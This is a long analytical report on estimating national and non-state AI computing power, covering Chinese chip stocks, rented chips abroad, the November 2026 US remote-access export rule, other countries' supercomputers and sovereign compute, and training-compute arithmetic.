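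The estimate also combines clusters built for one company, which that company can use all the time, with shared clouds, where Chinese customers compete with everyone else for chips. In a shared cloud, the number of chips they could rent may be much larger than the number they use on a given day. Analysts who reuse the 1.03 million figure should define it as ChinaTalk does, as computing that Chinese companies can access.

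### The total for China

Adding the rented chips to those inside the country gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Location of the chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| In China | 1.82 million | 1.4 to 2.7 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 2.2 to 4.0 million |

ChinaTalk gives a wider 90% range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million. Those limits equal the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. The range in the table assumes independent errors and uses the same square-root method as the in-country range.

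The errors in the smuggling and rental estimates may not be fully independent. A chip that arrives in Malaysia and then disappears may be in China or in an unrecorded Malaysian data centre. If analysts count too many such chips as smuggled, they may count too few as rented, and these errors partly cancel out in the total. But both figures could also be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips needing over 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which suggests more smuggling than ChinaTalk assumes.

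The total of 2.8 million is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with 9% inside China and 5% rented. ChinaTalk's article calls this "about an eighth", but it is closer to a seventh. These are shares of access, so everyone else isn't limited to the remaining 86%. American customers, for example, could presumably rent some of the same chips in Southeast Asia.

By coincidence, the estimate for chips inside China at the end of 2026 is also 2.8 to 3.0 million, but it excludes rented chips. If the number of rented chips had stayed at about 1 million during 2026, the total would be 3.8 to 4.0 million, or about 9% of a world stock of at least 43 million. That assumption is doubtful because data centres in Southeast Asia grew for most of the year and the US government restricted their supply at the end of it.

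### An estimate from the demand side

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing China would need to train and serve its AI models. The two writers worked independently, compared results only after they had finished, and found that both had arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a demand-side estimate can work. Suppose a country's AI services produce 50 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and each token takes 80 billion operations. That is 4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ per second. An H100 chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, but may achieve only a tenth of that when serving users. The services would then need about 460,000 H100s, or 230,000 if the chips achieved a fifth of their peak, not counting any used for training.

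The agreement makes it less likely that the supply-side total is badly wrong. A large hidden stock of working chips, for example, should show up as more AI services and larger models than the recorded chips could support. But a demand-side total cannot show where the chips are. China could have 500,000 more smuggled chips and 500,000 fewer rented ones, and the total would be the same. The methods also measure slightly different things, because a supply-side count includes idle or broken chips. ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude, and that it would be shocked if the figure were much more accurate.

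### Can a company train a large model on rented chips?

ChinaTalk's article argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use their rented computing for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. A reader replied in a comment that latency should not prevent training abroad, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data out of the country were probably the bigger barrier.

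The delay in sending signals between Beijing and Johor would matter little if the whole training run took place in Johor, because the chips there would exchange their results with one another, not with Beijing. Johor is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, and light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre, so a signal needs at least 45 thousandths of a second to go there and back. That is thousands of times longer than chips in the same hall take to exchange data.

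The company would need the long-distance connection mainly to send the training data at the start and download the model at the end. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 2 terabytes and takes about 27 minutes to download. Video collections are much larger, but a company can fly them in on hard drives.

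Latency prevents a company from using all the rented chips as one machine, so the useful figure for training is the size of the largest rented site. ChinaTalk's total does not show that size.

Data rules are a more serious obstacle, but only for some data. A company can send public web pages and computer code abroad much more easily than its Chinese users' conversations. An army would be even more reluctant to send its records. Chinese companies could therefore do a model's general training abroad and then adjust it at home with sensitive data, since the adjustment takes far fewer chips.

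US officials also think that training on rented chips is possible. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, says the rule is meant to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. This is a regulator's judgment rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. For planning purposes, a large rented cluster should count as able to train a model unless there is evidence that it cannot.

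### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026. It concerns companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea.

| Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|
| Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country | They know the chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies a significant volume of computing |
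| The owner or operator of a data centre abroad, or another party making the transfer | The data centre starts to provide this computing after the chips have arrived |
| A data centre that was already providing it | It wants to continue after a 90-day grace period |
| Anyone who sends advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Always, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements |

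Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one.

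BIS singled out the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The licence requirement for those countries also affects renting, because it applies regardless of what the exporter knows about the final customer. A company that wants to send chips to a new data centre in Johor must apply for a licence even if no Chinese tenant has signed up, unless the exemption for American companies applies. Elsewhere, an exporter needs a licence under the new rule only if it knows about the Chinese customer. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

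Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, as the official text had scheduled. Data centres that were already serving companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. TechSpot wrote on 18 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly applied the 90 days to pending chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional period of 30 days.

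### What the rule leaves open

BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, will decide case by case on applications for data centres that serve Chinese companies, so it may approve some. Its officials may also disagree with those who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted publication "to the bitter end". The number of licences BIS grants will be better evidence of the rule's effect than its text.

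Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of computing power. To reach the 20,000 H100-equivalents in the invented claim about Country A, a customer staying below the threshold would need at least 27 data centres that were not linked to one another. The threshold limits training much more than inference, because these data centres would be nearly useless for one large training run but could run a finished model for many users.

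The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an online service shows each user. ByteDance depends on such systems and also develops large language models. The same chips can often run both, so an inspector who found the chips would still need to know what they were running.

Data centres that already have their chips could keep serving Chinese customers without a licence after February, but they would "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would seriously harm an operator that needs new American chips every year, but one that plans no further purchases might accept them. There may also be legal disputes. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as contestable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*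 reports that in June 2026 BIS had told bona fide data centre operators they did not have to stop using chips they already held, provided their activities were otherwise consistent with export rules.

The rule's most obvious gap is that it covers chips sent abroad but not those in the United States. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in 2009 but does not entirely overturn it.

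Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow BIS to regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled technology directly. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate has its own version. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, Wise (2026) advises cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of their foreign customers. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among the measures to come. If the Act does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

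Better records of who rents chips would help analysts even if no customers lost access. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the proposal has not taken effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies and predicts similar checks under the Remote Access Security Act. The November rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those investigations may give US officials a much better count of rented chips than ChinaTalk could make, but the public may never see it.

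### How reliable rented access is

A company that rents chips depends on the provider, the provider's suppliers and at least one foreign government. Events since the rule took effect show how quickly these parties can withdraw. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

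Most of these reports concern computing that Chinese companies expected to get but were not yet using. The attempted sales could affect computing already in use, because a tenant may lose its chips if the operator finds a buyer. If all the rented computing in ChinaTalk's estimate disappeared, China's total for the end of 2025 would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, a loss of over a third. For the end of 2026, the loss would be about a quarter, because China has added so many chips at home.

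Host governments have reason to cooperate with Washington because, in the rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The provider can also learn a lot about its customers. It knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. A steady load on 20,000 chips for three months would suggest a large training run even if the customer encrypted all its files. Without special protection for data in use, someone who controls the machines may be able to read the data or copy the model. The provider may also have to answer questions from its own government or from Washington. A company training a commercial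 chatbot can tolerate these risks much more easily than an army working on weapons or intelligence.

A country that rents chips abroad could lose access to them in a war. The provider could close the account, by choice or on the host government's orders, or damage to undersea cables could slow or break the connection. Planners should therefore not assume that an opponent could keep running its military systems on rented chips. The chips it has at home are a better guide to what it could run.

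But a customer that has already trained a model on rented chips and downloaded its parameters can keep running it on its own chips, including slower domestic ones, after access is cut off. Rented computing can therefore matter in a war even if access ends on the first day.

This affects how a planner should word and date a claim. Suppose Country A were on the list of embargoed countries and one of its military contractors was already renting 20,000 H100-equivalents when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A 90-day training run started that day could finish just as the grace period ended on 17 February 2027. A run started on 1 December would need about twelve more days, and the provider would have to get a licence or accept the consequences.

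## Assessing other countries and smaller actors

Published estimates of AI computing power are much cruder for most countries than for China. Analysts can rarely add up a country's imports, domestic production and smuggling, because few countries make AI chips and nobody has estimated the other two amounts. It is better to start with how a country or smaller actor gets its computing power, because that determines what to count and who could cut it off.

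### Five routes to computing power

| Route | Example | What to count | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machines with imported chips | Eni, an Italian energy company | Chips on site | The chip supplier's government, which can block replacements |
| A national or local cloud run by a US company | Amazon's data centres in Cape Town | Chips the actor can reserve | The operator and the US government |
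| A shared regional facility | EuroHPC, a joint European supercomputing programme | The actor's share of machine time | The partner governments |
| Chips rented abroad | African firms that use data centres in Europe or the United States | Chips under contract, and for how long | The provider or the government of the country where the chips are |
| Downloaded models on modest hardware | Criminal groups | Servers able to run the model | Almost nobody, once the download is complete |

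Most countries get computing power through several routes at once, and capacity from one route may not substitute for capacity from another. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* against treating a national supercomputer, a private training cluster and a commercial cloud region as equivalent. A cloud region is a local group of data centres through which a provider sells computing, and it may contain very few AI chips.

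Shared machines are the easiest to miscount, because crediting every partner country with the whole machine would count the same chips many times. JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 23,500 AI chips. A country entitled to a hypothetical 5% of its time would get about 430,000 chip-days a year, roughly a quarter of the 1.8 million in the Country A example. If the centre's schedule allowed it, the country could use about 1,200 chips all year or the whole machine for 18 days.

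### Machines running in Europe and Japan

The speeds below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), published in June. The chip counts are derived from the number of cores in each TOP500 entry, except the count for ABCI 3.0, which comes from Prabhakar and colleagues.

| Machine | Owner or operator | Linpack, petaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | EuroHPC, in Germany | 1,000 | 7.92 | 23,500 Nvidia GH200s |
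| HPC7 | Eni, in Italy | 571.5 | 4.3 | 13,700 AMD MI300As |
| Fugaku | RIKEN, in Japan | 442 | 2.0 | None |
| LUMI | EuroHPC, in Finland | 379.7 | 2.35 | 11,700 AMD MI250Xs |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST, in Japan | 145 | 2.37 | 6,128 Nvidia H200s |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank, in Japan | 135.4 | 3.3 | 4,100 Nvidia B200s |

JUPITER is less than half as fast as LineShine on Linpack, but the two are practically equal on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test. Each of JUPITER's GH200 chips does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the machine provides roughly 23,500 H100-equivalents. That would meet the 20,000 in the Country A claim if one user had the whole machine for three months.

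CHIE-4 is a better guide to Japan's AI computing than Fugaku, the country's most famous supercomputer. CHIE-4, which belongs to a telecommunications company, ranks only 21st on Linpack but is 65% faster than Fugaku on HPL-MxP. It uses B200s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, so it is equivalent to about 9,000 H100s.

A company can matter as much as a state in high-performance computing. Eni owns two of the ten fastest machines on the list, HPC7 and the older HPC6.

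Supercomputers supply a small part of Europe's AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the continent's share of the world's AI computing at roughly 5%. That would be about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and JUPITER supplies just over 2% of that 1 million. The 5% is an assumption, which the forecasters lowered from earlier estimates of 6% to 7%. They also favour a more ambitious European policy in their scenario, so they have some interest in a low starting figure.

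### How the Emirates came second in the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked countries by AI computing power. It put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China came seventh with 400,000.

The Emirati figure is larger than the whole world's supply at the end of 2025. It also conflicts with the same article's count of 188,000 Emirati chips, because each chip would have to match 123 H100s to reach that figure. Google's TPUv7 matches about 2.3, so 188,000 chips that fast would add up to only 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the published figure.

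TRG Datacenters does not say that it counted planned sites, but that is the most likely explanation for its Emirati figure. It gives the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity, and Europe 2031 lists a 5-gigawatt Emirati project among sites that companies or governments have only announced. TRG's figures also imply 3.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, three times what SpaceX's Colossus 2 achieves with current chips, which again suggests that the company counted planned sites.

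Counting planned projects distorts countries' rankings as well as the totals, because some owners publicise their projects and others hide them. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is more than four times the figure in this ranking.

The table lists running and planned computing capacity separately. The figures for planned capacity come from Europe 2031. They are based on public statements and may include projects that will never be finished.

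| Place | In operation | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 2 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026 | A total of almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, CHIE-4, Fugaku and commercial data centres | Sites of several hundred megawatts |
| United Arab Emirates | No reliable national total | 5 gigawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III and others, with no reliable national total | 3.5 gigawatts at three sites |
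| India | About 38,000 chips in a government-backed pool | 5 gigawatts at three sites |

When the partners in the Emirati project announced it in May 2025, they expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to electrical power, that would support about 235,000 H100-equivalents, which would be a large addition for any country outside the United States and China but is 1% of the figure in the ranking.

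Saudi Arabia has at least one sizeable machine in use, Shaheen III at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) covers its graphics-processor section. India's figure comes from its government, which said in late 2025 that researchers and start-ups could rent the pooled chips at a subsidised price. The pool mixes several types of chip in many data centres, so its total is a poor guide to the largest model anyone could train there.

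Europe's planned AI gigafactories should also be counted as announced capacity. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects seven of these computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. Seven of that size would hold about 30 times as many chips as JUPITER.

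The date in a claim determines how much weight such plans deserve. For a claim about December 2026, only chips that are running count. For one about 2029, an analyst could add sites that already have a power connection and chips on order, and give a range for the rest. Plans for very large sites need particular caution. Europe 2031 found plans for almost 24 gigawatts of such sites in six countries (the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil). By comparison, the whole world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026. The paper rates multi-gigawatt projects in those six countries as riskier than similar projects in the United States or Europe.

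### More countries, but most capacity in a few

More countries appear in the TOP500 than in the 1990s, but the list's computing power has become more concentrated. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) added up the peak speed of each country's machines on the list, for 56 countries over three decades. The top 5% of countries held 58% of the total in 1993 and 65% in 2023.

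The rise of seven percentage points is weaker evidence than it looks, because "the top 5%" may not be the same number of countries in both years. In 2023, 5% of the 56 countries was about three. If the 1993 list had covered only 20 countries (an invented number), the top 5% would have been a single country, and three countries holding 65% is less concentrated than one holding 58%. The share held by a fixed number of countries is easier to interpret. In 2023 the top four had 74% of both the machines and the computing power.

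Newer lists are still top-heavy. In June 2026 the ten fastest machines, located in six countries, supplied 53% of the combined Linpack speed of all 500. Counting machines gives a very different impression of how computing power is distributed. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts 162 systems in the United States, about 154 in Europe, 44 in Japan and 30 in China. Europe has nearly as many systems as the United States but perhaps a fourteenth of its AI computing.

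The TOP500 barely covers public clouds, where anyone can rent AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an Oxford study (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), maps these clouds and sorts countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host cloud chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI chips.

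A later census by the same team covered nine American, Chinese and European providers that together had about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the team found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only such host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

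The census is good evidence that most countries have no AI chips from the big cloud companies, but it is little help in estimating how many the others have. The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method records whether a type of chip is available in a region, not how many there are. For example, the European Union had 27 AI-capable regions and the United States had 26, although American capacity is many times larger. A country in the "desert" may have private or government machines that the census leaves out.

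Countries without local chips can rent computing power through the cloud, but the poorest countries rent very little. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports, while low-income countries' share rounded to zero. These figures cover all cloud services, so they show a general lack of access rather than the use of AI chips in particular.

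An analyst who counted data centres would overestimate how much AI computing Africans can get locally. Africa has more than 140 data centres, including 64 in South Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), but its companies and researchers have mostly had to use cloud regions in Europe or the United States. Electricity is also unreliable, with daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa.

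### Who controls a machine with ties to three countries

JUPITER is in Germany and belongs to a European programme. The French company Bull built it, using processors from the US company Nvidia. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish three things: the amount of AI computing on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can host a lot of AI computing even if foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips.

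Each party has a different kind of power over the machine.

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the host country | Cut the electricity, seize the building, or order the operator to refuse a customer | Replace the chips or the operator's specialist staff |
| Operator, and its home government | Close accounts, inspect how customers use the chips, or shut the service down remotely | Stop the host from taking the hardware |
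| Chip supplier, and its home government | Refuse new chips, spare parts and software support | Take back chips that already work |

More than one country can have a legal claim to the same computing power. A state has authority over what happens inside its borders (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that the United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. Actual control also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the state can enforce its orders.

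To see how often operators and hosts have different nationalities, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies' share of the total investment was 5%, which the researchers think is an underestimate because Chinese projects are poorly documented.

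The American share by value could be higher than 48%, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. American companies had three-quarters of the rest. However, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, mix existing projects with planned ones, and measure investment, which is only a rough proxy for computing power. The study therefore shows that American operators are common abroad, but it does not give a reliable figure for the AI chips they run today.

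For a planner, the period being assessed matters as much as the legal position. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf and the host government wants to use it for a purpose that Washington forbids, the company can refuse in peacetime. If the government seized the site, it could probably run downloaded models on the chips there, provided it found people able to manage the systems. But it would receive no new American chips, and its advantage would shrink as faster ones came into use elsewhere. What the host could do for 90 days may therefore differ from what it could do for five years.

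Many governments now pay for "sovereign" AI services to reduce such dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over computers and data, but can also tie a country more closely to its supplier. CIO Dive's summary of the study gives the example of Nvidia's customers, who would find it costly to switch to Intel or AMD. OpenAI's offering may give a country better access to leading models, but no more control over the underlying systems.

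NVIDIA, an American company, advertises that its technology is in 81% of TOP500 systems. That figure is not its share of AI chips, because much of the technology is networking equipment, which 376 of the systems use. TOP500 counts only 276 systems with accelerators from any maker. NVIDIA is still the main supplier of AI chips.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

All three states are under strict US export controls, and none publishes a credible count of its AI chips. Their absence from the top ten of the TOP500 is weak evidence of how much computing power they have, because the list is voluntary. Judging by Microsoft's Eagle, an H100 contributes about 39 teraflop/s on Linpack, so about 70 of them would reach the June 2026 entry threshold of 2.66 petaflop/s, and a state could hide that many in one room.

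Russia has the best-documented machines of the three. Its fastest on the November 2021 TOP500 list was Chervonenkis, owned by the internet company Yandex. It ranked 19th with 21.5 petaflop/s and used 1,592 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 500 H100s. By June 2026, a machine of that speed would have ranked just outside the top 100.

Western suppliers stopped selling to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but chips still arrived. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, citing trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold up to eight AI chips, so the shipments could have included almost 8,900 chips. If they did, and all were H100s, this route supplied 44% of the 20,000 H100-equivalents in the Country A example.

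The evidence supports the view that Russia is far behind the United States and China in AI computing, but it does not rule out that Russia could assemble 20,000 H100-equivalents. No outside observer knows how many other routes exist, whether the chips went to one owner, or how many are running.

The public evidence on Iran is older and thinner. In 2021 the government unveiled Simorgh, a supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflop/s. That is a fifth of the speed now needed to enter the TOP500 and, if the figure refers to 64-bit arithmetic, about what 14 H100s can do. Five years later, Iran could have far more computing power than this, because smugglers could carry many more chips than that in a single lorry.

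Public evidence about North Korea mostly concerns how its people use AI rather than what hardware they have. In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts used by state-affiliated hacking groups from Russia, Iran and North Korea. These groups had been using models that ran on American chips in American companies' data centres. Hardware sanctions had no direct effect on that use, and counting the chips in North Korea would not have revealed it.

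A cautious planner would therefore assess each of these states' ability to train a model separately from its ability to run one. The planner can reasonably assume that Iran and North Korea cannot train a leading model at home. Confidence in this is moderate for Iran and somewhat higher for North Korea, which is poorer and short of electricity. But it would be unsafe to assume that either lacks the computing power to run a good model. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about one terabyte, and a single server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold it.

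### Criminal groups and other non-state actors

Criminal groups have no national statistics, customs records or visible data centres, and for most purposes they don't need the computing that analysts look for in states. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models.

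An attacker who uses an open model doesn't need to train anything. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put the leading Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. An attacker who uses resold access needs no AI chips, because the work runs on the provider's machines under another customer's account. In both cases, the attacker's own hardware is weak evidence of what the attacker can do.

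Criminal groups almost certainly lack AI computing comparable to ours, but knowing this is of little use for defence. A more useful claim would name the task and the level of access, for example that a particular group cannot keep 50 AI agents working for a week. An analyst could test this by checking the price of rented servers and stolen accounts, and how quickly providers detect and close those accounts. The number of agents matters because one person can supervise many, so a small group can attempt more attacks than its size suggests.

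The warning covers only attacks that the agency and its partners noticed, so it cannot show how many they missed or how much of the rise AI caused. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it saw.

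## Judging what the chips can do

Two actors with the same number of AI chips can build very different AI models. One may keep its chips busy while the other's wait for data, or one may use training methods that need far less computation. To judge what models an actor can build, an analyst has to estimate from its chip count how much computation the chips would actually perform.

### The training formula

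The computation in a training run, in FLOP, is the product of four numbers:

> number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

Epoch AI lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 teraflop/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If 10,000 H100s run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35% of that peak, they perform 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 17.5% of peak, the total falls to about 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the owner would need 20,000 chips or 180 days to do the original amount of work.

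Researchers estimate the computation needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their sections for each token, so researchers include only the parameters used for each token.

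In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) applied this rule to two Chinese models. LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active at a time. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot has not disclosed its training data, so Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens and estimated about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the rule gives.

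| Fraction of peak achieved by 10,000 H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Days to train LongCat-2.0 | Days to train Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 33 | 80 |
| 17.5% | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 160 |

A training run the size of Kimi K3's fits into 90 days if the chips run at 35% of their peak performance, but takes more than five months if the same chips run at half that rate.

These figures cover only the final run. Developers also use computation to test designs and data on smaller models beforehand and to refine the model afterwards. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of a programme's total computation, so developing a model like Kimi K3 could take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. In the invented claim about Country A, 20,000 H100s at 35% of peak would supply 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is enough for two final runs of this size but less than half of what a whole programme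 would need.

### What lowers the fraction on Chinese hardware

The fraction achieved depends on how fast the chips compute while they are working and how much of the time they make progress. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Cunningham uses 30% for the speed, the figure Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 chips. He assumes that 40% to 75% of the elapsed time is productive. Multiplying the two gives an overall fraction of 12% to 23%. This may be too high for an ordinary customer, because Huawei's engineers had tuned the Pangu Ultra run and larger clusters are harder to keep busy.

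Networking is one cause of the loss. Nvidia's NVLink connections between chips carry up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip. Huawei's system, used in a 384-chip machine called CloudMatrix, reaches less than half of that, according to Epoch AI. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and plans groups of 8,192. But Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that full-speed links between so many chips would be impractical. Nearby chips therefore get faster connections than distant ones, whereas any two chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data at full speed.

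Limited memory makes the networking problem worse. A chip with little memory can hold only a small part of a model, so developers have to split the model among more chips and send more data between them. Meituan reported that memory was its main bottleneck in training LongCat-2.0.

Huawei's software is also much younger than Nvidia's. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2007, and Huawei introduced an equivalent in 2019. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt their programs. This part of the gap could shrink without any new chips, so an estimate of the fraction achieved can go out of date.

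Failures slow training because one broken or slow machine can hold up thousands of others, and staff then have to restart the run from its last saved copy. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation by half, but it gives no starting figure for either, so neither claim helps in a comparison with Nvidia.

Finally, many of China's chips cannot work together on one model. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Chips from different makers use different software, connections and number formats, and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model on chips from several makers. Owners of non-Huawei chips can still use them for inference and small experiments, which frees Huawei's chips for the largest training runs.

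As with rented chips, the size of the largest single site matters more for training than the total across sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Running at 18% of their peak 16-bit speed, near the middle of Cunningham's range, Horinger's chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for eleven training runs the size of LongCat-2.0's. That assumes one customer could use every chip, which is unlikely. The chip count is also uncertain, and Cottier and Bye's 90% range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

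Colossus 2, the American site with about 14 times Horinger's capacity, would do about 27 times as much training if its chips achieved 35% of their peak. The gap for inference is narrower. The table gives Cunningham's estimates of how many Huawei chips match one Nvidia GB300, a leading current chip.

| Basis of comparison | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
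| Peak arithmetic | about 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 |

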